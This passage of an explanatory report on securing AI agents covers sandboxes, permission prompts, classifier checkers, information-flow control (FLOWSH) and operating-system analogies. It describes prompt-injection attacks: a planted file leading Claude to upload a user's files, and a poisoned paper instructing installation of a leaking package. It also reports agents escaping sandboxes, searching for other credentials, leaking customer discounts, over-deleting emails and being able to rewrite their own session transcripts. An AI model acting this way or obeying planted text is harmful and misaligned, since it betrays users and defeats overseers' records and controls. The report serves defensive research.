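Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function, so that API was on the list of approved destinations. A planted file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files through the API to an attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function available there, including uploads to other people's accounts, rather than as marking a safe address.

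Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. It could do this because it runs the API and issues the tokens. A company that allows access to a code-hosting site or a file-storage service may have no such token to check, so it would have to work out which of the service's functions can send data to strangers. A tool that performs one operation is often easier to secure than access to the whole domain.

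An agent that can edit a project folder can also ruin it, and the damage may later spread beyond the sandbox. Suppose an agent adds a harmful line to a project's tests. The sandbox limits what that line can do while the agent works, but not when the developer later runs the tests outside it, under her own account. Somebody still has to review the agent's changes before anyone runs them outside the sandbox.

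A sandbox also cannot prevent harm caused by actions that the agent's task permits. The agent that sent customer 118 everyone's discounts read a database it was allowed to read and included the data in a reply it was supposed to write. Running it inside a virtual machine would not have prevented this. Researchers have proposed information-flow control for such cases.

### Hidden activity and broken parts

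Many companies install security software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack, such as a program reading password files. This software can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears to it as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. The isolation that confines the agent can therefore also delay a company's discovery that something has gone wrong. This is less of a problem with a process sandbox, whose processes run on the host, where security software can monitor them.

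Anthropic also found that established components were more reliable than those it built itself. The hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters proved dependable, while its custom proxy for enforcing Cowork's list of destinations failed. This is plausible because skilled attackers have tested the established components for years. But some custom work is unavoidable, since the files, destinations and credentials an agent needs differ from job to job. The sensible course is to keep the custom parts small and review them most closely.

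Anthropic's experience doesn't show that established components are safe against every agent. Prasakis notes that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in found and exploited a chain of flaws to escape their sandbox and reach the internet. NVIDIA adds that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported agents that exceeded their intended limits that summer. In all of these cases, the agents ran for a long time with weaker safeguards than usual, so the cases are better evidence of what capable agents can do than of how often ordinary ones escape.

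Independent comparisons of sandboxes are still scarce. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of four sandboxes, including Claude Code's, against six kinds of attack. None blocked every attack, though all were better than no sandbox. TNG had developed two of the four.

The protection a company can get depends largely on the agent's job. The isolated container suggested earlier for the wholesaler's sales agent leaves an attacker few ways to do lasting harm beyond falsifying the report. A coding agent that has to download packages, publish changes and edit a live project needs several of the kinds of access that an attacker would use.

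## Who or what decides whether an action may go ahead?

A sandbox can't block the actions that an agent's task requires, even though some of them may do harm, so someone or something has to judge each one. Coding agents commonly leave this decision to the user, and several can now use a second model instead. Researchers have also built systems that apply fixed rules about where data came from.

### What an approval rate measures

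Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

These rates don't prove that users were careless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action. A perfect reviewer would reject only that one and approve 99.9% of prompts, more than the 93% that Claude Code's users approved. Someone who rejected 7% of prompts at random would also approve 93%, but would catch only 7% of the harmful actions.

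A better measure is the share of harmful requests that people reject. To estimate it, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

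The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have clicked more freely than they would at work. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The artificial setting doesn't easily explain the drop within sessions, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Developers describe similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

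People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look, even after adjusting for how much they used agents.

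Some users avoid the prompts altogether. In Anthropic's figures from mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### What a prompt asks the user to know

Anthropic gives this command as one that office workers shouldn't have to judge:

```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

An agent might propose a command that searches the current folder and every folder inside it, and deletes each file whose name ends in `.tmp`. Many programmers could work out what the command does by reading it. To decide whether to allow it, they would also have to know which folder the agent was in and whether any program needed those files.

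Other commands, like `make test`, reveal little even to an expert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives `python3 setup.py` as another example. The paper examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and the way people reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

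People seem to do better when a prompt describes an action they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried 18 actions, involving areas such as email, purchases and private data, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of those seven. This is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the participants saw only 18 prompts, many of which deserved a refusal.

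A product can also ask for approval less often and at a more useful point. Claude Code can present a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. Many rejections probably concern the design rather than any danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. In its comments to NIST, Anthropic recommends plan review and warnings before irreversible actions, with approval of single actions as a backstop. But a plan has to be short enough to read, and it can't include a command that the agent chooses only after reading malicious instructions in a README.

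Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking permission about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. They supervise the whole task instead of each step. This can stop an agent that spends ten minutes going in the wrong direction, but not one that deletes a database in one second.

### A second model as the reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides in place of the user whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions skip this check, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. For the rest, including shell commands and web requests, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the tool results, which might contain an attacker's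 instructions.

The classifier first gives a one-word answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The harness reports any block to the agent, so that the agent can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

Anthropic designed the check mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions. An overeager agent interprets the user's goal correctly but goes further than the user would approve. For example, an agent that lacks a login for one step of its task might search the computer for other credentials and try them.

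In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is overeager, the expected results are:

| | Total | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions | 9,990 | 9,950 | 40 |

About five of every six blocks would be false alarms, though a false alarm usually means only that the agent has to try again. Using only the quick first answer would miss 0.7 of the ten overeager actions, but it would block about 850 harmless ones.

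The 83% comes from only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or between one and three of the ten. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for the classifier to catch too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it.

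The later figures are better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. Anthropic gave no new false-alarm rate, but about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block.

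In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to production systems themselves.

### When the user hasn't stated the limits

Independent tests on ambiguous requests gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tasks in which the limits of the request are deliberately unclear. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 128 of these tasks to test the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team.

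In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files too, and the checker approved the action. Across all tasks, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of forbidden actions. None blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

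Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and gave the checkers the same actions again:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
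| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The added rules were complete because they came from the benchmark's answers, and a busy user's instructions are rarely that complete.

Replacing the checker with a stronger model from the same company did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 only because the model refused to give a final judgement, which Claude Code treats as a block. In another set of tasks, the change raised the number of permitted actions that were blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

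These results don't contradict Anthropic's 89%, because a clearly dangerous command is easy to recognize, while a command that deletes a colleague's files looks just like one that deletes the user's own. A user who read the prompt carefully might catch the mistake because she knows what she meant, whereas the checker reviews every request but has to infer her intent.

Keeping tool results away from the checker can also make it miss forbidden actions. Whether a job may be cancelled can depend on who owns it, but the cancel command may contain only the job's number, while the owner appears in an earlier command's output. In Yang and colleagues' tests across several models, checkers given the rule but not the earlier outputs missed 60% of forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when they could read those outputs. But the outputs could also contain planted instructions to the checker, a risk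 the tests didn't cover.

Willison objects to relying on AI for this protection at all because its decisions are non-deterministic, and he prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and the network. Tests by Yang and colleagues support his description of the decisions as non-deterministic. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

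### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and allows or blocks an action according to the labels of the data the action depends on. It does not judge whether a command looks dangerous. Denning published a mathematical model of this idea in 1976.

Kim and colleagues use two labels. The first says whether the data is trusted or untrusted. The second lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and only people who could read both may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, the readers of a summary of both are:

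{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A could otherwise learn something from the second document, and D something from the first.

Two basic policies use these labels. The integrity policy allows an action only if the decision to take it and its relevant details depend only on trusted data. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

The wholesaler's price leak shows how they work. Customer 118's message is untrusted, and the staff and customer 118 may read it. The table of all customers' discounts is trusted, but only the staff may read it. After the agent reads both, its context is untrusted and only the staff may read anything based on it. The confidentiality policy therefore blocks the reply to customer 118, even if the model treated the customer's story about a new transparency policy as true.

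Under the integrity policy, the agent couldn't send any reply, because every customer's message is untrusted. A company can instead require an action to satisfy at least one of the two policies. The agent may then answer customer 118 using data the customer is allowed to read. It may also send private data to an outsider if everything it has read is trusted, for example when an employee asks it to email a contract to a new supplier.

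### From planners to the shell

Labels can quickly become too restrictive. Once an agent reads a single web page, its whole context is labeled untrusted, and the agent may lose permission to do anything important. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues) and FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues), reduce this problem by using two models. The main model plans the work and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot act on it.

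Suppose the user asks the agent to schedule a meeting on the date given in an email. The quarantined model finds the date, and the harness stores it as a variable with the email's labels. The main model can put the variable in a calendar request without reading the email or the date, so an instruction planted in the email never enters its context. Before the request goes out, ordinary code checks the variable's labels against the policies.

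Checking an action in advance works well when a tool has a clear purpose. A request to send an email names the recipient and contains the text, so a program can check both before the email is sent. The text of a shell command often does not include this kind of information. The command can also move data without showing it to the model, for instance by copying a private file into a public folder. The labels on the model's context would then not cover the private data.

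A cautious system could treat all shell output as untrusted and private and ask the user to approve every command, but that would bring back the prompts that people stop reading.

### FLOWSH and the planted package

Kim and colleagues built FLOWSH, a shell with information-flow control that checks what a command does while it runs. In their example, a user asks an agent to find research on a topic and compare it with her project, which has a private design document. One of the papers the agent downloads, `acme.pdf`, contains an attacker's instructions to install a package called `acme-compare` and run it on that document. The package would send the document to the attacker.

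A user who approves one command at a time might well accept both steps, because installing a tool for a comparison seems normal. A loose sandbox would allow them too. A strict one would stop the attack, but it would also block the web access and the private files that the task needs. FLOWSH handles each command as follows:

1. The agent passes the command to FLOWSH with the label of its context. By this point it has read the paper and the design document, so the context is untrusted and only the user may read it.

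2. FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens. A proxy handles every network connection. FLOWSH adds the labels of these files and servers to the command's label.

3. The command's file changes go into a separate layer. The command can use its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.

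4. The proxy checks the policy before it forwards a network request, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. If the policy forbids the request, the proxy doesn't send it. The agent can then ask the user to approve another attempt.

5. When the command ends, FLOWSH checks its file changes. It applies them if the policy allows, and otherwise asks the user to accept or discard them all.

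With ⊔ as the sign for combining labels, the label in the second step is:

label(command) = label(context) ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of servers contacted

In the example, the search, the downloads and the reading go ahead without a prompt. FLOWSH prompts the user only about `acme-compare`, warning that it could overwrite protected files and leak private data. This warning is far more useful than a prompt showing `pip install acme-compare`.

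FLOWSH also stores labels with the files, so the labels outlast the session. If an agent reads a poisoned README and saves a note about it, the note is still labeled untrusted when a later session opens it. This would help against memory poisoning.

The method is designed to overestimate what is private. If a command opens a private file without using its contents, everything the command produces still counts as private, including files it wrote earlier. This causes some unnecessary prompts.

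### How FLOWSH performed

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on the 89 shell tasks of Terminal-Bench and on 17 office tasks of their own, such as triaging bug reports and scheduling meetings. They ran each task three times. In the first setting, each system asked for approval of every action it couldn't guarantee was safe, and a simulated perfect reviewer answered. In the table, "Basic labels" is the cautious system that asks about every shell command.

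| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Basic labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the loose sandbox, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. It also completed fewer tasks, by 7.9 percentage points on the office tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. In 21 Terminal-Bench runs, it failed because the task needed a program that kept running in the background, and FLOWSH stops every program when a command ends.

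The reductions may be smaller in practice, because few products with a loose sandbox would ask about every action they can't prove safe. Real reviewers also make mistakes. Fewer prompts should help them, since attention fell in Anthropic's study. In 39 of 45 attack runs, FLOWSH's first prompt was about the attack. But Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people make better decisions with the information FLOWSH gives them.

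In the second setting, nobody was available to approve anything. The researchers used 19 attack cases and assumed that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model produced, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. Of the attacks that reached the model, all 51 succeeded with the loose sandbox, 3 of 39 succeeded with the standard sandbox, and none of the 40 succeeded with FLOWSH.

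This protection left many office tasks unfinished. Without a reviewer, FLOWSH completed 58.8% of the office tasks, compared with 94.1% for the loose sandbox. It completed every run that used only trusted data, but only 6 of 27 that combined untrusted and private data. Many useful jobs need both, such as answering customers from company records. The gap was smaller on Terminal-Bench, at 61.8% against 77.9%. Completed tasks also took 17% to 34% longer than with the loose sandbox.

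### What the labels leave out

FLOWSH's threat model assumes that the agent's set-up is trustworthy, including its model, standing instructions and tool descriptions. It therefore doesn't cover an MCP server that puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. It also assumes that everything on the user's computer outside the agent is trustworthy.

Trusted data can still lead to a harmful action. The agent that deleted 1,270 emails instead of 30 was following its user's own words, and both policies could have allowed the deletion. A user can also deliver an attacker's instructions, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. If the file of login keys counted as trusted, the tested policy would have let the agent send it out. A stricter policy could require every recipient to be a permitted reader, whatever the source of the request, but it would interrupt ordinary work more often.

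The guarantees also depend on labels that somebody has to supply. In FLOWSH, the user or an administrator sets default labels for files and servers and lists the files to protect. A separate program labels the results of MCP tools. For the office tasks, Kim and colleagues chose the file labels to fit each task. On Terminal-Bench, they marked the task files as trusted and public, which partly explains why FLOWSH asked so few questions there.

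They also marked package registries as trusted on Terminal-Bench. This makes installations convenient, but if an agent invents a package name that an attacker has registered, it could install the attacker's code under a trusted label. Each web server also gets a single label, even though a server like GitHub may hold both a company's private code and comments from strangers, which need different labels.

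Ordinary users may not want to make such decisions in advance. In another part of Yan's study, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions.

This group saw 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who approved every action, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. It also blocked 14.5 points less than a model that reviewed each action. When asked, participants with rules approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. All the groups supervised the same simulated day, but their permission systems differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with rules approved more. The results do suggest that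 a company that wants firm limits should set them itself instead of leaving the choice to each employee.

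## Is this a new security model or an old one applied to a new kind of program?

FLOWSH is new, but the model of labels behind it dates from 1976. Sandboxes and narrow access roles are also much older than agents. Agents may therefore need only a stricter use of existing security theory, not a new one. The answer affects what companies build, because a company that sees an agent as an ordinary untrusted program will invest in sandboxes and permissions, while one that thinks the old model fails will also look for ways to check what the user meant.

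### Programs that nobody vouched for

Since at least the 1960s, computers have run code that their owners didn't choose. On a time-sharing system like the one with Hardy's compiler, customers ran programs that the operator hadn't read. Cloud providers rent parts of one physical server to companies that may compete with each other, and phone owners install apps from strangers. These platforms limit what each program can reach in case it is hostile, so their security doesn't depend on predicting what the program will do.

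*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program or user to access a file or other resource. It must be impossible to bypass, the programs it governs must not be able to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it works correctly.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for designing such protections. These include least privilege and complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles for software that might be faulty, because nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws.

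Both principles govern what a program may access, regardless of where its code came from. When a program tries to open the payroll folder, a reference monitor checks whether that program has permission. The check is the same whether a developer wrote the code last year or a model wrote it a second ago.

On this view, the mistake is to treat an agent as a trusted application and run it under the manager's account. AWS takes roughly this position, arguing that agents don't require "a new security paradigm", although existing practices have to evolve. It recommends a "security box" of fixed rules outside the agent, which everything the agent does must pass through. AWS sells products for building such a box. It also thinks specialised AI agents might one day replace some of the fixed rules, which would make the box much harder to verify.

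The wholesaler's email tool, which can send mail only to the sales director, comes close to being a reference monitor for outgoing mail. It runs outside the agent's container, so the agent's scripts can't alter it, and a reviewer can read all of its code. As long as the container has no network connection, the agent can't send the report any other way. The tool can't verify the figures in the report.

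*Ring-0 by Default*, the comparison of coding agents with operating systems, applies Anderson's three conditions to common defences for agents:

| Defence | Can the agent bypass it? | Can what it governs alter or override it? | Can someone verify it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Sometimes | Yes | No |
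| Checks on each tool call | No | No | Partly |
| Information-flow control outside the model | No | No | Partly |
| Sandbox on the host computer | No | No | Yes |

Prompt rules fail all three because they reach the model in the same stream of text as the attacker's instructions. The grades in the lower rows are somewhat too high. A check on tool calls protects only the calls it covers, and shell commands got around the checks in file tools. A reviewer can verify a sandbox's policy in advance, but can hardly verify the millions of lines of kernel code that may enforce it. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in escaped their sandbox through a chain of flaws.

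### Four reasons to think agents are different

People who think agents need a new security model usually point first to the mixing of instructions and data. Li and colleagues, in their paper for Perplexity, want new "security abstractions" for agents, but they also call agents "the latest and perhaps most severe instance" of a problem that every computing platform has had. Desktop computers, websites and phones each got new protections without anyone discarding least privilege.

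An operating system can also assume that an attacker controls a program and limit the damage, so it doesn't need the program to keep instructions and data apart internally. FLOWSH treats an agent this way once the agent has read untrusted text. The agent may then be unable to do its job, as happened in most of FLOWSH's unsupervised office runs that combined untrusted and private data. A phone can deny a suspicious game access to the owner's email, but an email agent has to read messages from strangers and answer them.

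The next argument is that an attacker who takes over an agent may already have all of its user's access, whereas one who takes over an ordinary program often has to gain more. OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, told NIST that private equity firms had let AI assistants use partners' logins to research possible acquisitions, and that insurance companies had agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs recorded this work as done by people, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a person or an agent had made a decision.

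This serious fault has a familiar remedy. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked in February how AI agents differ from other software agents and whether current standards would need to change. In an August blog post, NIST recommended giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system they work for, and thought many uses would fit existing methods for delegating access. A separate identity makes an agent's actions traceable and lets an administrator give it less authority than its user has, but it doesn't determine how much authority a particular task needs.

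The argument about intent starts from least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires, so somebody has to know the job. The developer of the monthly sales program knew it in advance, but an agent is given its job in a sentence when it runs, and the job may change halfway through. Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, a trade group for software companies, told NIST that "static policy enforcement" is difficult when an agent keeps switching between tools.

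A defender of the old model can answer that access controls have never depended on knowing what someone intends. A bank limits what a clerk can do, requires a second signature for large payments and audits the rest. A company can apply similar controls to an agent, and it can also write down rules that it used to leave unstated. The automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved far fewer forbidden actions once the request included the missing rule.

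This answer covers a lot, but not the case of the user who wanted 30 emails deleted and lost 1,270. The intended and actual deletions use the same operation on the same mailbox, under the same account. A reference monitor could cap the number of deletions or ask for confirmation, but it can't determine which emails the user meant. This is the hardest of the four arguments to answer with existing methods.

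The last argument, which Li and colleagues also make, is that agents act at machine speed. Agents combine the speed of ordinary programs with the discretion of people, but neither is new by itself. Engineers already have ways to slow down or reverse fast actions, such as rate limits, transactions and the 48-hour delay that Railway added to deletions.

These methods only help if products apply them properly. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that when researchers stopped a background task in Claude Code, the tool reported success but the process kept running. That is a fault in one version of a product, and fixing it requires no new theory.

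Another reason, according to BSA, is that agents' non-deterministic behaviour makes them hard to control with rules. This is true of rules that depend on predicting behaviour, but not of rules that limit access.

### Comparing 116 mechanisms

Processors have levels of privilege called rings. The operating system's kernel runs in ring 0, the most powerful, and ordinary programs usually run in ring 3. *Ring-0 by Default*, by Xiang Li and others at Nankai and Tsinghua universities, argues that an agent in effect runs everything in ring 0, because any text it reads can lead to an action with the user's full authority. This is too strong if taken literally, since a user's account normally can't change the kernel, but the paper's main point is that the agent has no levels of privilege inside it.

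The paper treats the agent as an operating system. An agent shares the computer's resources among several activities, controls access to them through tools, and keeps information that affects later sessions. In this comparison, the model is the processor and the harness acts as the operating system.

The researchers took 116 mechanisms in 19 areas, such as files, networking and memory, from standard textbooks on operating systems. They then looked for an equivalent of each in the documentation of five agents, in source code where it was public, and in research published since 2022. Starting from textbooks has an advantage over starting from known attacks, because it can reveal protections that nobody has thought to attack yet. The results were:

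| Verdict | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Works in essentially the same way | 11 | Reading files |
| Exists, but without reliable enforcement | 26 | A path check that the shell can bypass |
| Exists, but works differently | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its full state |
| Missing | 65 | A memory limit for each task |

Seven of the 11 equivalents are ordinary functions. The other four are protections, such as sandboxing, that all work at the boundary between the agent and the host computer. The missing mechanisms include all six for limiting resource use and nine of the 12 for files.

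The researchers based 84 of the 116 verdicts on their own analysis of how agents are designed, and the rest on published evidence or on 13 experiments with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The experiments covered 25 mechanisms, confirming 16 verdicts, making seven more precise and changing two from "missing" to "exists, but without reliable enforcement".

If the 84 untested verdicts were wrong as often as the tested ones, about seven would change, and Li and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. This is a rough estimate. They chose to test mechanisms that couldn't be classified from documentation alone, so those verdicts may have been less certain than the others. But both changes came from the mechanisms first classed as missing, so the error rate in that group was at least as high as the overall 8%. Moving a mechanism from "missing" to "exists,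 but without reliable enforcement" is a small improvement, and those two groups together contain 91 of the 116.

The experiments were also limited to one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and to runs without a user. They usually repeated each test involving the model only five times. They tested whether a boundary existed and did not measure how often an attack would succeed.

A more basic objection is that an agent may not need all 116 mechanisms. A spreadsheet program has no memory limits for its tasks either, because the operating system can limit the whole program. An agent also runs on an operating system, and a container can restrict its memory, files and network access. The paper excludes these outer limits from its verdicts because it is about protection inside the agent.

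Protection inside the agent matters when it works with several parties that warrant different levels of trust. The host can limit the agent as a whole, but it can't distinguish a user's request to open a file from one that came from a skill or a poisoned note. It also can't separate sub-agents that run under the same account. In all 45 experimental runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder whenever its parent could. The count of 65 is therefore most worrying for agents that load many skills or use many sub-agents, and less so for agents that do a single job in a fresh container.

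### Five problems without a ready-made defence

Li and colleagues identify five problems that existing operating-system defences don't solve, because each defence depends on something that agents lack.

First, an agent writes its own audit log. In an operating system, the kernel records what programs do, and the programs can't change the record. With their permission checks off, Claude Code and Codex could rewrite the transcripts of their own sessions.

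The second problem is that agents trust the saved sessions they resume. Each of the three products was tested eight times with a forged message added to its transcript, and every time it loaded the message as if the user had typed it. An attacker would need write access to the user's files, but a malicious package could get that.

Agents also have no trusted clock. This matters when an agent must wait for a code freeze to end or check whether a certificate has expired. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs because the agents checked the computer's clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

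The fourth problem is that a failed tool call returns an error message as text, whereas operating systems report many errors as fixed codes. Whoever controls the text can influence what the agent does next. Finally, an attack that keeps an agent busy runs up a bill for tokens, and an operating system has no limit on that spending.

It is reasonable to call these problems new for today's agents, but most have fairly conventional solutions. A harness can keep the log where the agent can't write to it, sign saved sessions and supply the time itself. AWS already recommends protecting logs from agents, and compares an agent that can edit its log to an employee who can do the same. A spending limit would deal with much of the cost. Error text, another case of instructions mixing with data, is harder to handle because an agent often needs to read it to fix its script.

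### A different comparison, with similar results

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch et al., May 2026) instead treats the model as an untrusted user, the harness as the kernel and tools as system calls. This comparison better supports the argument that the security model is an old one, since operating systems have always had to handle users who make mistakes or mean harm.

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents chosen for their different priorities: IronClaw emphasizes security, Nanobot keeps its code base small, and Nvidia's NemoClaw wraps an existing agent in a protected environment. Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities, and running the agents safely required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques could fix many of the flaws, but that some of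 the agents' abilities are insecure by design.

They left out coding agents because they considered those agents' tools and privileges more tightly controlled. That looks optimistic given the gaps that *Ring-0 by Default* found in three coding agents. The two papers disagree about which part of an agent corresponds to which part of an operating system, but both call for enforcement outside the model.

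### What companies told NIST, and what NIST has done

The responses to CAISI's request for information contain both positions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's summary, reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring novel threats and that security concerns are slowing their adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

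Wallsten and Oh Lam report that many respondents, including Amazon, Microsoft and several trade groups, wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks. This preference is weak evidence about whether the security model is new, because companies that have already paid to comply with one framework have good reason not to want a second.

Several respondents, including Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, also wanted at least one deterministic check outside the model, citing the failure of defences that rely on the model to refuse. Such a check is very close to what Anderson described in 1972. CCIA wanted defences based on the model's reasoning as well, and compared the two to a car's seatbelts and its driver.

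NIST guidance has consequences even when it is voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use it to judge whether a company was negligent, and they expect insurers and government buyers to adopt it. They also warn that if NIST picks one company's design for agent identity, competitors will have to build around it.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Monitoring is already part of ordinary security, but the proof gives it more weight relative to checks before release.

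The most relevant document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. Much of the technical advice is traditional, including least privilege, a strict list of network destinations and a fast way to stop an agent. It also advises organisations to limit communication between agents and to expect agents to often find and exploit security flaws.

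The document adds a category called the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and those actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary security incident. The category partly fills the gap that Anthropic and Microsoft had complained about. It would probably cover the agent that sent a message through a calendar invitation, if the company wanted a person to approve outgoing messages. The case of the deleted emails is less clear, because the user did ask for a deletion.

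The definition includes "implicit" policies, so an investigator may have to work out what the operator would have forbidden. NIST, NSA and CISA have kept the old controls but made the operator's intent part of deciding whether something went wrong.

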